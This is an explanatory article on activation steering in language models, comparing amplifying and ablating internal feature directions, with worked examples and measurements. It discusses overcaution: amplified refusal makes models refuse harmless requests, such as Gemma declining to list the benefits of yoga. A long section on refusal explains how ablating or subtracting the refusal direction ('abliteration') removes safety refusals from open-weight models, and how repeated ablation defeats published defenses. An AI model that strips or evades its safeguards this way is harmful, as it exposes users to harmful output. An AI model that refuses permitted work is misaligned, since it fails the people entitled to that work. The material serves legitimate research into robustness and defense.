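# Amplifying desired features versus ablating undesired ones for controlling model behavior

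## How a model's internal features are found, strengthened and removed

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a neural network's behavior by editing the numbers that pass from one stage of the network to the next while it runs. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, which generate text by predicting one small piece at a time. More familiar ways to change such a model's behavior are rewording the prompt and training the model further, which alters its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, and usually the weights too.

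Someone who wants a more truthful model can strengthen an internal signal that accompanies truthful answers, or weaken or delete one that accompanies false answers. For some behaviors the two edits are mathematically equivalent, so either will do. For others they differ in how well they generalize to new inputs, how easily they can be undone, and how much else they change in the model.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

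A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words). It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the running vector for each token as a residual stream. It is only the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. The stream's value at one layer and one token is an activation, written h.

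This additive design makes steering possible. A vector that an engineer adds to the stream reaches later layers just as one added by an earlier layer does, and it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network remove information by reading a component and writing back its negative. A model may therefore be able to cancel an engineer's edit.

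A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the user being angry. Some features can be found by looking at single neurons, because some neurons respond to only one thing. But often one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes this partly to superposition. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

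Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a unit vector u, and the dot product h·u (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) measures how strongly the feature is present. Because feature directions are only nearly at right angles, an edit along one slightly shifts the readings along many others. The hypothesis does not cover every feature. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model represents the days of the week as a circle. But enough features behave like directions for edits along directions to work, and that success is some of the better evidence for the hypothesis.

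### Finding a direction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, found directions with a single subtraction. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. When they multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the stream while the model processed another prompt, the continuation became more loving. They called the technique activation addition. It needs only two short runs of the model to find a vector, whereas earlier researchers had used gradient descent, which they had to run again for each vector. When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without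 the vector.

A vector from one pair of prompts carries along everything else in which the two prompts differ. Nina Rimsky and colleagues therefore averaged over many pairs, in a method they named contrastive activation addition. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the line from there to the general form, the difference in means:

v = (average h on prompts with the feature) − (average h on prompts without it)

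Averaging over the pairs cancels differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those that are consistent. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector u. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used between 204 and 900 contrasting pairs for each of seven behaviors, built a separate vector at every layer, and picked the layer where steering changed the behavior most. In three of the four models, this layer was 35% to 52% of the way through the network. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, it was 63% to 70% of the way through, so the best layer in one model can't be assumed to be the best in another.

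The method takes little compute and has become the default, but it detects only a shift in the average. If two sets of prompts produce activations with the same mean and a different spread, v is zero and the method finds nothing. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises the general objection that differences between means leave out part of what separates the two sets. A large gap between the means also doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap and how well the resulting vector steered.

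Difference in means also requires a researcher to know in advance what to contrast. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry, or latent:

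f_i(h) = max(w_i·h + b_i, 0)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents' directions d_i:

ĥ = b + Σ f_i(h) d_i

Training adjusts w, b and d to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty, λ Σ f_i(h)‖d_i‖, on total latent activity. The penalty produces sparsity because it is lowest when few latents account for each activation. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. After training, researchers label each latent by reading the texts on which it fires and writing down what those texts seem to share.

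The reconstructions are approximate and left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. It is also unclear whether a learned dictionary is necessary. For 82% of the latents they sampled, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron that correlated with the latent above 0.3, which suggested that the dictionary captured something the neurons did not show. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons (those in the part of each layer that processes every token separately) are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are.

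A latent's label is also a guess about what amplifying it will do. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model toward the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Steering with features chosen for their apparent meaning greatly raised the model's scores on a personality questionnaire but did not change its behavior. The features apparently represented how the model describes such a character rather than what would make it act like one.

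### The operations

In the formulas below, h is the activation before the edit, h' is the activation after it, v is a steering vector, u is a unit direction, and a is a strength the user picks.

| Operation | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h' = h + a·v | Shifts every activation toward the feature by the same amount |
| Subtraction | h' = h − a·v | Shifts every activation away from the feature by the same amount |
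| Scaling | h' = h + a(h·u)u | Enlarges whatever amount of the feature the activation already has |
| Ablation | h' = h − (h·u)u | Takes out the whole component along u, leaving 0 |
| Re-centered ablation | h' = h − (h·u)u + (m·u)u | Replaces the component with its usual value on neutral inputs, whose mean activation is m |
| Clamping | h' = h − (h·u)u + c·u | Fixes the component at c on every input |
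| Capping | h' = h − max(h·u − τ, 0)u | Lowers the component to τ where it exceeds τ, and otherwise does nothing |

Plain ablation is the same as clamping a feature at 0, and re-centered ablation is the same as clamping it at the neutral average. Addition and scaling both count as amplification, but Glass and colleagues point out that scaling cannot introduce a feature the activation lacks, because it only multiplies what is already there.

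Because ablation is linear, an engineer can build it into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − uuᵀW. The edited model then runs at its normal speed without steering code. A constant offset cannot be built into those matrices. Ablation can also remove several directions at once by projecting out the subspace they span.

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, while ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if either of two directions can produce a behavior on its own, adding one will induce the behavior, but ablating it won't stop the other from producing it.

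### Two worked examples

If a feature's component h·u is 0.5 on neutral inputs and 4 on target inputs, the ones that bring out the unwanted behavior, subtracting 4 along u takes the target inputs to 0. It also takes the neutral inputs to −3.5, because subtraction removes the same amount from every input. The model may never reach −3.5 in ordinary use, and its behavior there is hard to predict. It may show the opposite of the feature, or its text may become incoherent. Ablation also takes the target inputs to 0, but it moves the neutral ones only from 0.5 to 0. Subtracting only 3.5, the gap between the two groups, takes the target inputs to 0.5, where the neutral ones started, but still pushes the neutral ones to −3.

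Ablation's advantage here depends on the neutral inputs having values close to 0. Suppose instead that neutral inputs have a value of 5 and target inputs a value of 9. Ablation sets both to 0, which moves the neutral inputs by 5, more than the original gap of 4 between the groups. Re-centered ablation, with a neutral mean of 5, lowers the target inputs to 5 and leaves the neutral inputs unchanged. A cap at 6 lowers the target inputs to 6 and also leaves the neutral inputs unchanged.

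Neutral inputs average 5, but their individual readings vary. If they range from 4 to 6, re-centered ablation sets them all to 5 and loses whatever purpose that variation served, while the cap at 6 leaves them unchanged. However, the cap lets target inputs keep a slightly raised reading, and someone has to choose the cap's value.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that real models look more like the second example. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and most behaviors are usually present to some degree, so a reading of 0 doesn't necessarily mean "absent". They tested this on refusal, a model's habit of declining requests. In one model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the re-centered version produced coherent text. Their full method also adds a·v after re-centering.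 At a = 0 the average activation matches examples without the behavior, and at a = 1 it matches examples with it. The same value of a should then produce the same behavior on any input. Plain addition doesn't ensure this because it ignores how much of the feature was already there.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a way to choose a cap from data, though its own edit is a floor, which uses min in place of max to raise readings that fall too low. The researchers computed the component over 912,000 sampled responses, tried several percentiles of the distribution as the threshold, and kept the 25th, which gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. A threshold set this way depends on the text used to compute it, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

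Clamping a sparse autoencoder's latent works in the same way, with the latent's own value in place of h·u: h' = h + (c − f_i(h)) d_i. The rest of the activation is unchanged, including the part that the dictionary missed. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent that fires on errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its highest natural value, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to minus five times that value and supplied code with a misspelled variable name, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. The encoder never returns less than 0, so 0 already means that the feature is absent. The negative clamp therefore goes well past removal, to a value that no input could produce, as the −3.5 did in the first example.

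### When strengthening the good and weakening the bad coincide

Sometimes the wanted and unwanted behaviors are opposite ends of one direction, so strengthening one weakens the other, whether or not that is intended. If v points from the unwanted end to the wanted end, adding v is the same edit as subtracting the reverse vector. Sentiment behaves roughly like this. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a vector from negative to positive text in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones. The reversed vector had a win ratio of 0.21 on positive prompts and 0.72 on negative ones.

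Ablation differs from amplification even when the desired and undesired features are opposite ends of one direction. Ablating the sentiment direction removes both the cheerful and the gloomy end, so an engineer who does this to make a model less gloomy also loses that direction's contribution to cheerfulness.

When two behaviors have separate directions, raising one leaves the other where it was, and an activation can score high on both. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are separate in this way by construction. They cannot go below 0, so a latent's opposite, if the dictionary contains one, is a different latent. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, pushing the dark-triad features downward gave only partial control. The Machiavellianism score fell from 3.00 to 2.64, for instance, but the features did not work cleanly in both directions on every dimension. Different antisocial behaviors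 also responded to different features, so an edit against one behavior could leave the others intact.

A vector computed by difference in means can strengthen one feature and suppress another at the same time. Suppose the good examples raise one feature by 3 and the bad examples raise a separate feature by 4. Subtracting the bad average from the good average gives a vector with +3 of the first feature and −4 of the second. If adding this vector improves the model's behavior, researchers can't tell whether strengthening the first feature or suppressing the second caused the improvement. To find out, they have to locate the two features separately and edit them one at a time.

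The angle between two directions does not reliably predict how steering along one will affect the behavior associated with the other. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward each of about 50 behaviors and scored the output on 67. Among pairs where steering toward each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Vector similarity cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering. Raj found a correlation of only 0.29 between the similarity of two behavior vectors and the effect of steering with one on the other's behavior.

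### Measuring what an edit does

Researchers set some prompts aside to test whether a change holds on new inputs. Raj split the data for each behavior into three parts, for building the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and final testing, and made no adjustments after seeing the final test data. The score was the probability the model gave to whichever of two answers showed the behavior. Steering shifted that probability by 0.125 on average in the data used to choose settings and by 0.124 in the final test, so the effects carried over almost fully to new questions of the same kind. They were weaker when the subject changed. Raj built vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on questions about language technology and tested them on politics, and vice versa. Vectors that had clearly worked on their original subject typically kept slightly less than half of their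 effect on the other.

Steering free-form writing is even harder. In Raj's test, the model that judged the texts gave a hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 4, of 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether the vector was added or subtracted. The test used only 24 prompts per behavior, but it shows that a vector that has the right effect on multiple-choice questions may not have it in prose.

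A vector can also shift behavior as intended on average but fail on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a contrastive vector pushes behavior the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. For any result, it is therefore worth checking what share of inputs moved as intended.

For reversal, the usual instrument is a relearning test: make the edit, train the model further, and see how much of the old behavior returns. Glass and colleagues put a number on this, which they call preservation:

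P = (original score − score after training) / (original score − score after the edit)

A value of 1 means the edit's effect survived in full, and 0 means the model returned to its original behavior. For example, they amplified brevity in Qwen3-14B, which cut its answers from an average of 30.8 tokens to 17.1. After one round of ordinary fine-tuning, the answers averaged 26.8 tokens, so P = 4.0/13.7, or 0.29. To check that a surviving effect came from the edit, they also put unedited models through one of their training procedures for comparison. A separate measure tracks how much of the weights' edited component along u has returned to its original size. The two measures can differ because training may restore a behavior in another way and leave the edit in place.

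Side effects are the most open-ended thing to measure, because researchers find only what they test for. In an early attempt, Turner and colleagues had GPT-2-XL complete factual statements with the wedding vector switched on and saw a negligible change, but they tested only one vector and one kind of question. Raj instead set a limit in advance, accepting a setting only if the model lost no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three standard tests of knowledge and common sense, with an allowance for sampling error. Of the settings that passed under the 1-point limit, only 37.5% still showed both the behavior and the preserved abilities on fresh questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit and 76.8% under the 5-point limit.

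The budget did not limit losses in other abilities. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the test was small and only 14 of 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Coherence needs a separate test because a model may still answer multiple-choice questions after losing the ability to finish a text. In the free-form trial, 12 of 288 matched sets of responses contained at least one that never ended.

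Ong and colleagues ran the broadest search for side effects. Between 33% and 50% of the behavior pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. Most of the variation lay along a single axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones, so many of these side effects may reflect a single change in how much the model writes.

All of these measurements need a baseline, because a large enough edit in any direction will have some effect. The baseline is a matched random control, which applies the same edit using a random direction of the same length. In the measurements by Ong and colleagues, random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median side effect of the real edits was 0.20 to 0.25.

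This test is fairly easy to pass because, as *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains, a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one of interest. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees, so *SteerCheck* matches its controls by how much they change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text, rather than by length. It also uses a tougher control, which rebuilds the steering vector from the same pairs of examples after randomly flipping which member of each pair counts as positive.

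A vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B outperformed all 320 random directions. Of the 320 vectors made with shuffled labels, 4 did better than the real one, enough for it to miss the strict threshold the researchers had set beforehand. But a quarter of the shuffled-label vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the 4 that outperformed it were all above 0.8, which makes them near copies of it. This similarity also makes another common result weaker evidence. Raj found that vectors with shuffled labels had an average effect close to zero, but such vectors point along the real direction about as often as against it, so their effects cancel in the average.

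## Refusal: adding and removing the same direction

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but a trained model may still answer some requests it should decline, or decline some it should answer. Researchers have therefore tried both to strengthen refusal and to remove it, often along the same direction in the same model. This makes refusal an unusually direct way to compare amplifying a feature with ablating it.

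### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, then tested the effects of removing and adding the resulting direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, and ablating the direction removed most of these refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give three benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous.

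They used two scores because a model can drop the stock refusal phrases without saying anything harmful. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B did not refuse, but explained that the Earth is round.

The effect carried over to new requests, but in some models it depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without its default system prompt and to only 23% with it. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 75% without its system prompt and 79% with it. Llama-2's prompt includes instructions to give safe and ethical answers, but adding the same prompt to the edited Qwen model made little difference. Llama-2 apparently kept some way of refusing that did not depend on the ablated direction.

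It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, and acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger. They also looked for it in four base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse anything. Readings along the direction were already high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, so safety training seems to have linked refusal to a representation the model already had.

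### Why subtraction costs more than ablation

Subtracting the vector lowered refusal about as much as ablating it. In Llama-3 8B, both edits left refusal phrases in 1% of responses, and the classifier labeled 16% of responses safe after subtraction and 15% after ablation. The edits differed in their effect on harmless text, which Arditi and colleagues measured as prediction loss. This loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token.

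One of the test texts consisted of the unedited model's own answers to 100 harmless instructions, so a higher loss meant that the edited model had moved away from its original behavior. Across the 13 models, ablation raised this loss by 0.003 to 0.07, and subtraction raised it by 0.10 to 0.60. In Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. These losses correspond to a typical next-token probability of 82% for the unedited model, 81% after ablation and 64% after subtraction.

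The geometry of the first worked example in the previous section explains most of this. Subtraction moves harmless requests as far as harmful ones, whereas ablation only moves them to 0, close to where they started. Arditi and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the readings in Gemma 7B, where subtraction pushed the harmless requests far outside their usual range.

Ablation did less damage than subtraction, even though the researchers ablated at every layer and subtracted at only one. However, they had chosen each direction partly because ablating it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests, and they applied no such filter to subtraction. On a standard set of instructions with answers written by another model, subtraction gave a slightly lower loss than ablation in four of the 13 models, all from the Llama families.

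### What removal did to other abilities

Ablation had little effect on most tests of general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.2. On ARC, a set of science questions, they ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 12 of the 13 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score, but Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points.

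TruthfulQA was different, with all 13 models scoring between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower after ablation. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, in categories that include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often has to reject the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there is no evidence that they are. The edited model suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth, such as fear of mass panic. Rejecting a false premise may share some mechanisms with refusing a harmful request, in which case this loss is hard to separate from the intended effect.

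But some of the loss came from an imprecise direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. Their search rewarded a direction for controlling refusal and penalized it for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. In seven newer models, ablating the optimized directions reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 56.7 with the optimized one ablated. Ablating the optimized directions still lowered every model's score, by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

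### When zero is not neutral

In the recurrent network where Marshall and colleagues got gibberish from plain ablation, harmless prompts seem to have had readings far from 0. They inspected its activations and found that ablation was a far stronger edit there than in Llama 2. They describe this failure in only one model, so their result doesn't show how often plain ablation goes this badly wrong.

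Marshall and colleagues also tested, on ten models including Llama 3 70B, whether one setting of the edit produces the same behavior on every request. With plain addition, it did not. In Llama 3 8B, a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so it answered a harmless request and refused a harmful one, while a strength of 1 made it refuse both. With the re-centered edit, the model answered both requests at 0 and refused both at 1. The same edit can therefore remove and restore refusal. Control was imperfect and worked best slightly outside the intended range, at −0.5 and 1.5. In some of the other models, no method fully controlled refusal. They also tried a more thorough way of erasing the concept, but it did not improve control and often made it worse.

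### More than one dimension

The title of the 2024 paper names a single direction, but one effective direction doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They searched for a set of vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, such that any combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

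removes refusal when ablated and induces it when added. Such a region is a cone rather than a full subspace, because a negative λ could work against refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions to begin with (5,120 in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

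These directions could still act on the same mechanism even if they are at right angles, because ablating one at an early layer can change what later layers write along another. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this when ablating an optimized direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, although the two were at right angles. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating either direction must not change how strongly the other is present at any layer, and still found several directions that influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did.

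The searches may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because they all used the same target responses, which the researchers had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. Even so, the results qualify the original finding. Editing one direction is enough to switch off most refusal, but it does not affect everything that can produce refusal.

### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

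The experiments so far used refusal to study the edits, but in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model safer. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and recorded which latents were active while the model refused a single harmful request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They amplified candidates from this group, kept the latent that raised refusal most consistently, and clamped its activation to 10 or 12 throughout each conversation. For comparison, they gave the unedited model a system prompt telling it to consider safety before answering.

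| Measure | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
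| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

WildGuard includes elaborately disguised requests, and XSTest includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Amplification clearly raised refusal of unsafe requests, including in attacks spread over several turns, although the researchers had found the latent from one blunt request. But it hardly helped the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and mostly made it more likely to refuse any request. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 52 points without steering, 50 with the latent at 10, and 28 with it at 12.

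The loss of general ability is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the ability tests. The model got more questions wrong in every subject area of MMLU and chose option C disproportionately often. Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy also reduced ability, sometimes by even more, so overcautiousness can't be the main cause. Like subtraction, clamping a latent at a high value on every token changes harmless inputs as much as harmful ones and can take them outside their normal range. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of unsafe WildGuard requests also rose, from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

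The safety prompt stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp did and left the ability scores almost unchanged. However, it raised refusal of disguised requests much less and caused more false refusals on XSTest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest applying the clamp only when a separate classifier gives an uncertain result for a request, so that most harmless conversations would be unaffected.

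### Removing only the false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, worked on the opposite error, in which models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. They computed a "false-refusal" vector as the difference between the mean activation for these requests and the mean for ordinary harmless ones. Ablating this vector in Llama-2 7B stopped the false refusals, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 46%. The vector overlapped with the one for true refusal.

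They fixed this by subtracting from the false-refusal vector its component along the true-refusal vector, then ablating only what was left. The same model then complied with 3% of harmful requests, while its compliance with safe requests from OR-Bench-Hard, the dataset the vector came from, rose from 15% to 66%. Compliance with these safe requests rose by 13 to 26 points in the four other models they tested. On two sets of harmful requests, compliance was at most about 6% in every model, though in Llama-2 7B it rose from 1.6% to 5.4% on one of them. MMLU and ARC scores fell by at most about one point.

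The improvement was smaller on safe requests from other sources. Compliance rose by 1.5 to 29 points on difficult XSTest questions, and on a third dataset, OKTest, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. So the edit removed the false refusals that resembled the examples used to build the vector, rather than false refusal as a whole.

Wang and colleagues achieved a much better trade-off than O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies don't directly compare ablation with amplification. They used different models and different ways of finding the feature, and they corrected opposite errors. Removing false refusals also doesn't help a model that complies with disguised harmful requests, which was the problem in Phi-3 Mini. Wang and colleagues' better result probably owes as much to the choice of vector as to ablation itself, since ablating the raw false-refusal vector in the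 same way had badly damaged true refusal.

### Training refusal to withstand ablation

Anyone who can download a model's weights can edit its activations, so refusal that depends on one direction is fragile. Ablating that direction is commonly called "abliteration". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal was fragile because ordinary refusals are short and alike. They fine-tuned three small models to respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. After ablation, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the ordinary versions.

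Before any attack, the new training lowered MMLU scores by about 1 point. Ablation then took 4.6 points off the retrained Llama-2 7B's score and left 11% of its responses incoherent, whereas the ordinary version lost 0.7 points and stayed coherent. This fits the idea that the longer refusals had tied refusal to other abilities, so an attacker could no longer remove it without damaging them.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests why uniform refusals are fragile. Training a model to begin its answer with a given token pushes its final activation toward the model's vector for that token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", every example pushes in the same direction. Labunets measures how concentrated the signal is by its stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share it. For the opening tokens themselves, the stable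 rank is 1/f, where f is the share of examples with the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals start alike and 4 if four openings are equally frequent.

In OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings were associated with higher stable rank inside the model and a weaker effect from ablation. This is a case study of one small model, and the training updates only partly matched the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models, so refusal training is unlikely to be its only source.

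Another approach trains the model to refuse while the direction is missing. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during a random share of training steps on harmful requests and rewards the model for refusing anyway. ReFAT recomputes the direction periodically because training changes it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablate the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also train the model to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer. They kept the original direction throughout because they found a recomputed one too unstable. They report about 95% fewer successful attacks across four model families and six kinds of attack.

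Other researchers edit the weights so that the direction is hard to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts later layers to read them correctly. The paper scores models by their log-odds of refusing, where 0 means that refusal and compliance are equally likely. In Gemma-2-9B, the defense raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, which still favors compliance, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 34%. In Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 5.7 to 7.8, but 5.7 already means near-certain refusal. Ablation had barely worked on the undefended model, so this result provides little evidence about whether the defense works.

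In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) add a decoy instead. On harmful requests, a few neurons produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. A difference in means then mainly captures the decoy, so ablating it leaves refusal in place. Decoys in random directions hardly helped. After ablation, Llama-3-8B complied with 85% of harmful requests with no defense, 72% with random decoys, and 1.8% with optimized decoys.

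They also ran the most demanding comparison of defenses so far, testing both the usual single ablation and an attacker who re-estimates and ablates the direction up to eight times. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier training methods that alter how a model represents harmful content. The figure for decoys under repeated ablation comes from a version that spreads them over more directions.

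| Defense | Harmful requests answered after one ablation | Worst case under repeated ablation | Safe XSTest requests answered, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | not given | 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1% | 75% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 58% | 98% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 60% | 60% |
| Decoys | 2% | 65% | 92% |

All four defenses nearly stopped a single ablation but failed under repeated ablation. ReFAT had a low figure in the first column, but its model also refused 40% of safe requests before any attack. Under repeated ablation, its text quality fell far more than the others', so some of its apparent resistance was poor output.

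A defense that worked on one model could also fail on another. Circuit Breakers cut compliance after a single ablation to 0% in Yi-1.5-9B but left it at 78% in Qwen3-8B. The decoys kept compliance below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison, although Muhamed and colleagues tried at least 15 settings for each version of their own method on each model and only three to five for the competing methods.

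These tests also leave out attackers who train the model further. As a comparison, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-3 8B on harmful answers, and its rate of refusal phrases fell to zero, slightly lower than with ablation. The weight-editing defenses also protect only models whose original weights were never released, because an attacker who has the original can ignore the protected copy.

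## Sycophancy, hallucination and other traits pushed up and down

Researchers have added and subtracted directions for many traits besides refusal. Raj ran one of the more carefully controlled comparisons, on seven behaviors in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up facts or accepting a false premise), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct (favoring the model's own continued operation), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward sooner) and coordination with other AI systems.

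### Steering under a limit on losses

Raj chose the layer first. A quick scan added and subtracted each behavior's vector at every layer, at a strength of 1. A finer search then covered nine layers around the best one, with strengths a from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. If ΔB(a) is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behavior, the chosen layer is the one with the largest value of

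(largest ΔB(a) for a > 0) + (largest −ΔB(a) for a < 0)

This makes the layer a compromise between the two signs, and it may not be the best one for either.

The strength came next, separately for each sign. Raj took the strength with the largest gain in behavior among those that met the following condition on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense about how everyday scenes continue):

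lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

ε is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength qualified, Raj set it to 0, leaving the model unsteered. Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behavior still clearly moved in the intended direction and all three ability tests met the condition again.

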